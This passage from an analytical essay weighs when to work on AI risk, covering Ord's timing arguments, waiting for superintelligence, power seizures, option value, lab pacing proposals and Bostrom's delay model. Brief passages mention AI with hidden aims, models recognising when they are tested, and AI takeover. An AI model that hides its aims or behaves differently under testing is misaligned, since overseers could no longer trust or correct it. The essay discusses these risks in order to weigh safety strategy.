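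Other work does more good the earlier it happens. Ord's examples include "course setting", or checking whether a whole effort is heading the right way. If altruists are training specialists in one danger when they need people who can switch between dangers, they waste more effort every year until they notice. Skills are also more useful when people learn them early, since a degree at 25 is useful for forty years of work and a degree at 55 for about ten. Recruitment and savings need time to grow. Some projects also have stages that must happen in order. Builders can't put up the twentieth floor of a skyscraper before the nineteenth, however many of them a firm hires, and deep research may need a similar sequence of results. Ord was least sure about the need for sequential stages, because examples from business suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

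Ord thought it plausible that specific research did less than a tenth as much good in 2014 as it would later, while work on growth or direction might do ten times as much. He therefore wanted more work on growth and direction over the next decade. He relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate was an even chance of human-level AI by 2040. That decade is over, and Lifland and colleagues now think AI better than the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. By Ord's reasoning, now is the time for direct work on AI, unless such forecasts are badly wrong.

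Even in 2014 he made an exception for early research that helps others decide what to work on. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he had seen how much early foundational work on misaligned AI mattered. He had attended the seminars for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013. A donor at that time could have funded those seminars, though not tests of today's models.

Owen Cotton-Barratt gave Ord another reason for some early direct work. If a danger comes sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it, so each extra year of work counts for more. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that it comes when the field has done 100 person-years of work, and a 90 per cent chance that it comes after 10,000. If the value of one more person-year is 1 divided by the total so far, then its expected value comes from

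the early case: 0.1 × 1/100 = 0.001

the late case: 0.9 × 1/10,000 = 0.00009

The early case matters eleven times as much, although it is much less likely.

In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord says that governments prepare too little for an early arrival of transformative AI, but that people already working on AI risk may be betting too heavily on one. His median date is 2038, with an 80 per cent range from 3 to 100 years away. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a new book keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would have if transformative AI were certain to arrive later than that.

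That discount depends heavily on the forecast. Suppose a five-year project would do three times as much good as one that takes effect immediately. If there is a 20 per cent chance that it comes too late, it is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 times as much as the quick project. If the chance is 60 per cent, it is worth 1.2 times as much, and above two in three the quick project is better. Ord was writing eight months before METR's assessment of Anthropic led other forecasters to move their dates forward.

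### When better AI makes waiting worthwhile

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a plan for people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The plan is to work only on giving it good aims and leave other problems until later. The reasoning is that if its aims are bad, it will take over and the other problems won't matter, and if its aims are good, it can solve them for us.

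MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some tasks. If AI will soon find new drugs much faster than people can, continuing to search without it helps only the patients who need treatment before then. But waiting for AI fails if a problem arrives before AI that could solve it, or if the good solutions are no longer available by then. It also fails if the work takes time that AI can't shorten, or if the people in charge can't or won't use the AI.

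For example, suppose a danger is six years away, and AI that does research ten times as fast is three years away.

| Task | Start now, without AI | Wait for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Five years of research | Finished after 5 years | Finished after 3.5 years |
| One year of research, then four years of negotiation | Finished after 5 years | Finished after 7.1 years, too late |

The research can wait, even though people working alone would need as long for it as for the treaty. If researchers started now and switched to AI after three years, they would finish after 3.2 years, but their three years of work would save less than four months compared with waiting for AI. Work on the treaty must start now, because its negotiators still need four years.

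MacAskill and Moorhouse expect similar delays when officials have to learn a new subject or voters have to replace a leader. They also recommend some early work, such as collecting good data or stating a problem precisely, because it lets AI help sooner. When research runs ten times as fast, a three-month head start allows as much research as two and a half years at the old speed.

### Four tasks

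Making AI systems safe is the task we should be least willing to leave to superintelligence, since we would need to trust the AI before relying on its help. Some of the work will still be easier once the dangerous system exists. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects safety research to go fastest in the weeks or months after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system and use it as an assistant. A donor doesn't need to pay today for every test of a future model. But before that period begins, the testers need training, computing power and permission to examine the model, or they will miss much of it.

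Somebody also has to decide what a safe AI should do. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an AI instructed to obey both the US constitution and the president. If the president orders something that may be unconstitutional, how sure must the AI be before it refuses? People can work on that question now, and the answer will matter as soon as governments rely on AI.

Preventing seizures of power is also urgent. A leader who already controls an army could take over a country with less capable AI than the kind that could do it alone, so this danger probably comes first. After a seizure, nobody else could use a superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the new rulers would control it.

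Agreements against such seizures are easiest to reach before anyone knows who will win. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of gaining all the world's resources, and each values resources in proportion to the square root of the amount it holds. They could agree in advance that the winner will keep 80 per cent and give the loser 20.

Without the agreement: (0.5 × √1) + (0.5 × √0) = 0.5

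With the agreement: (0.5 × √0.8) + (0.5 × √0.2) = 0.67

Both countries gain by signing a sharing agreement today. Once one country has won, it values keeping everything at 1 and sharing at only 0.89, so it has no selfish reason to sign, or to keep a promise that nobody can enforce. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard, though they hope AI could help.

AI researchers have a similar opportunity that won't last. They could jointly refuse to work for any company or government that crosses certain lines, but refusing will have little effect once AI can do their jobs.

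Space settlement is a more distant problem, but the chance to influence its rules may come soon. Based on conversations with senior international officials, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on space by around 2027. The last agreement of that importance has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. But no country has ever been in a position to become far richer by breaking it, so its long life is weak evidence that a new treaty would restrain the winner of an AI race.

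Negotiators could ban missions beyond the Solar System unless most countries agree to them, and wait until people have better advice to decide who should own the resources there. Some rules could take effect only once a condition is met, such as the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Few people work on space law, so a small grant might reach a large share of its experts.

Population ethics is the best subject to leave until later. Progress on it doesn't depend on slow physical or political processes, and AI may eventually do the work much faster than people. It would still be useful to keep some human philosophers who could judge the AI's arguments. But governments may have to decide soon whether to let companies create huge numbers of digital minds, and which protections those minds should have. They wouldn't need to settle how to compare populations of different sizes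 before requiring that any mind able to feel can refuse tasks and say that it wants to stop.

### Keeping later choices open

In several of these cases, people would act now mainly so that others can decide later. Ord and MacAskill have described a large-scale version of this idea, the "long reflection". In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a low level and keep it there. People could then take as long as they needed to work out what kind of future would be best before doing anything they couldn't undo. MacAskill doubts that the full version will happen, and in *What We Owe the Future* he treats it as an ideal to approach by building a society that explores many moral views.

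Some people who work on AI safety apply the idea to the group that first controls very powerful AI. They argue that this group might have to stop others from causing a catastrophe, but should then return the larger questions to a process that lets people's morals improve. It would have been a tragedy if the Romans had fixed their values for ever 2,000 years ago, and our values probably contain mistakes too. If the group handed over these questions properly, it would hardly matter who its members were, because any group would leave the same choices open.

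The proposal also relies on the group giving up its power. Its supporters reply that anyone competent enough to make such an AI safe would probably understand why they should give it up. But technical skill is poor evidence of restraint, and the person who controls the AI may not be the one who made it safe.

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open so that someone can make it later with better knowledge. Suppose people must eventually choose between two kinds of society, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and nobody knows today which is better. Fixing the choice now is worth 0.5 on average. Leaving it open helps only if later people are free to choose, know enough to choose well, and want to. If the chances of these are 80, 80 and 50 per cent, and they are independent, all three conditions hold in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 32 per cent of cases. The value of waiting then depends on what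 happens in the other 68 per cent:

If the result is no better or worse than a random choice: 0.32 + (0.68 × 0.5) = 0.66

If a selfish ruler usually decides, with a result worth 0.2 on average: 0.32 + (0.68 × 0.2) = 0.46

Keeping the choice open is better in the first case and worse in the second.

People sometimes defend work to prevent extinction on the grounds of option value, even if they doubt that the future will be good. They argue that if life turned out to be mostly suffering, our descendants could decide to end it, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. But the worst futures are probably those in which the beings who suffer have no power and the powerful don't care, so nobody in them would be both able and willing to end life.

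A further objection is that no way of keeping choices open is neutral. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that people's final values may depend heavily on their first decisions about how to change their own minds. An assembly that lets members edit their own desires could reach different conclusions from one that forbids it. Even a simple voting rule can decide the result. Suppose three equal groups rank three proposals differently:

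- The first group prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

If people vote on two proposals and then vote between the winner and a third, the third always wins, so the person who sets the order chooses the outcome.

Protecting freedom is also a moral choice. A future that allows every way of life may also allow torture, and someone who cares most about suffering might want to rule out torture permanently.

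This objection defeats any claim to perfect neutrality, but some arrangements exclude much less than others. Free speech makes it harder to keep people ignorant, whereas an official religion enforced by AI would rule out nearly every other view. One test is whether people with very different values would accept an arrangement before they knew whom it would favour. This test is easier to apply to people alive today than to animals, digital minds or people who may never exist.

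### Who would make the later decisions

If AI settles the future in the 2030s, donors who wait will leave decisions mostly to people already alive, including themselves in ten years. They need to know whether those people will learn anything important in the meantime and still be able to act on it. A donor who hopes to help people in 2150 also needs evidence that the money and its purpose would survive until then, and that later people would be more willing than we are to act on what they know.

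AI advisers might help people choose much better, but only if people can get good advice and listen to it. In one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted a couple of months. Follow-up work suggests that the AI persuaded people mainly by citing relevant facts. This is encouraging for factual disputes, but less so for moral ones, where the two sides may already agree on the facts.

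Before relying on people advised by AI, we would need to know whom the AI serves. It could help a politician stay in office against the public's interest, or it could give only advice that serves the public. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that competition will favour honest AI, but customers may also pay for flattery. They add that civil servants in sensitive jobs often can't use the best models because of rules on purchasing and confidentiality. Governments can start changing those rules and training their staff now.

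Leaving decisions to AI systems requires the most evidence. Besides the sound aims and reasoning that Bentham's Bulldog asks for, we would need to know whether people could take the power back. Suppose an AI with good aims would choose well 95 per cent of the time, and people 70 per cent of the time. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI has hidden aims that would ruin everything. Handing over now would give a 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86 chance of a good choice, compared with 0.7 under human control. If another year of testing could halve the chance of hidden aims, handing over a year later would raise the chance of a good choice to 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90. A fair assessment therefore compares handing over now with handing over later, as well as with human control.

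More testing may not provide that evidence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the main current methods of checking AI's aims to become less reliable, and models to get better at recognising when they are being tested. AI could then become harder to trust just as its judgement becomes better than ours.

### Slowing AI to gain time

Most of these preparations would be easier if AI improved more slowly. Pachocki proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on "common limits" to AI development. The companies wouldn't cross a limit until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a better way to monitor its reasoning.

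He suggested basing the limits on perplexity, among other measures. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is, on average, about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and Pachocki thinks it tracks the emergence of surprising new abilities.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that the companies' figures aren't comparable. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total uncertainty of 120 units, but one divides it into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their averages per token are 1 and 0.75, so the second looks better. The companies could solve this by measuring uncertainty per letter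 instead.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This is a reason to slow down even if researchers succeed in giving AI good aims.

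Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own plan the same day. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants a legal "speed limit" to stop AI from building its successors without people. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's proposed principles for new laws also include outside evaluators working inside the companies with the same kind of access as employees.

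Anthropic answered Pachocki directly on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's figures for loss, a measure closely related to perplexity, and offered to work on shared limits. But he warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and noted that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. So a company could keep within a limit on loss and still make its models more capable.

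Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These measures relate more directly to the danger that worries Amodei, but outsiders would need access to a company's internal records to check them.

The delays Anthropic has announced are short. If AI is improving at twice its old pace, a six-week pause delays as much progress as used to take twelve weeks, but only at one company. Six weeks may be enough to fix a security weakness, but it is far too short to negotiate a treaty, and rivals can keep training in the meantime.

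MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the almost opposite strategy of speeding up some progress now. If people find the easy improvements early, AI will have fewer left to find when it takes over the research, so the fastest period of progress might be less extreme. This works only if people use the extra years to prepare. It may also be too late, if METR is right that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic.

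### What delay costs people now alive

Bostrom argues that the case for delaying superintelligence often ignores people who will die while they wait. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most diseases and stop ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

His simplest model asks what would maximise the remaining lifespan of people alive today. They can expect about 40 more years without superintelligence. If it gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it now, with a chance x of killing everybody, increases life expectancy if

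(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

But the choice isn't between now and never. If safety research reduces the risk each year, the best delay is

(1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which that risk falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. His formula then gives these delays:

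| Risk of launching today | Risk falls by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

If safety improves very slowly, people gain little by waiting. If it improves very fast, they don't need to wait long.

The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It uses a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, but 170,000 deaths a day come to about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year. With the lower rate in the formula, the best delay in the middle of the table rises from 8 months to about 11 years. The true best delay would be somewhat shorter, because the people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged.

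Bostrom deliberately leaves people who don't exist yet out of his calculation. At present death rates, a year's delay is worthwhile for people now alive if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. In the longtermist calculation, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay, so a year's delay needs to cut it by only a ten-millionth of a point. Population ethics therefore can't be left entirely until later, because anyone deciding whether to pause will rely on some answer to it, whether or not they have thought about it.

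Even people who agree on that answer may want different launch dates. An 80-year-old could die during a ten-year delay and miss the chance of a much longer life, while a healthy 25-year-old would probably survive it. Bostrom therefore argues that giving extra weight to people who are old, sick or poor favours an earlier launch.

In his more detailed models, the best course is often to move quickly towards AGI and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely, the period when safety research would achieve most. A company with a lead over its rivals could do this alone, but he notes that such leads currently last only a few months. A longer pause would need government action, and governments might exempt military projects, drive research to less careful countries, or create an enforcement system that later rulers could abuse.

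A pause that starts too early could also make people less willing to pause when it matters. And a pause meant to be short might never end, since there would be some reason to extend it at each planned restart date. Pachocki's proposal offers some protection against this, because the companies would agree in advance on what they had to achieve before going further.
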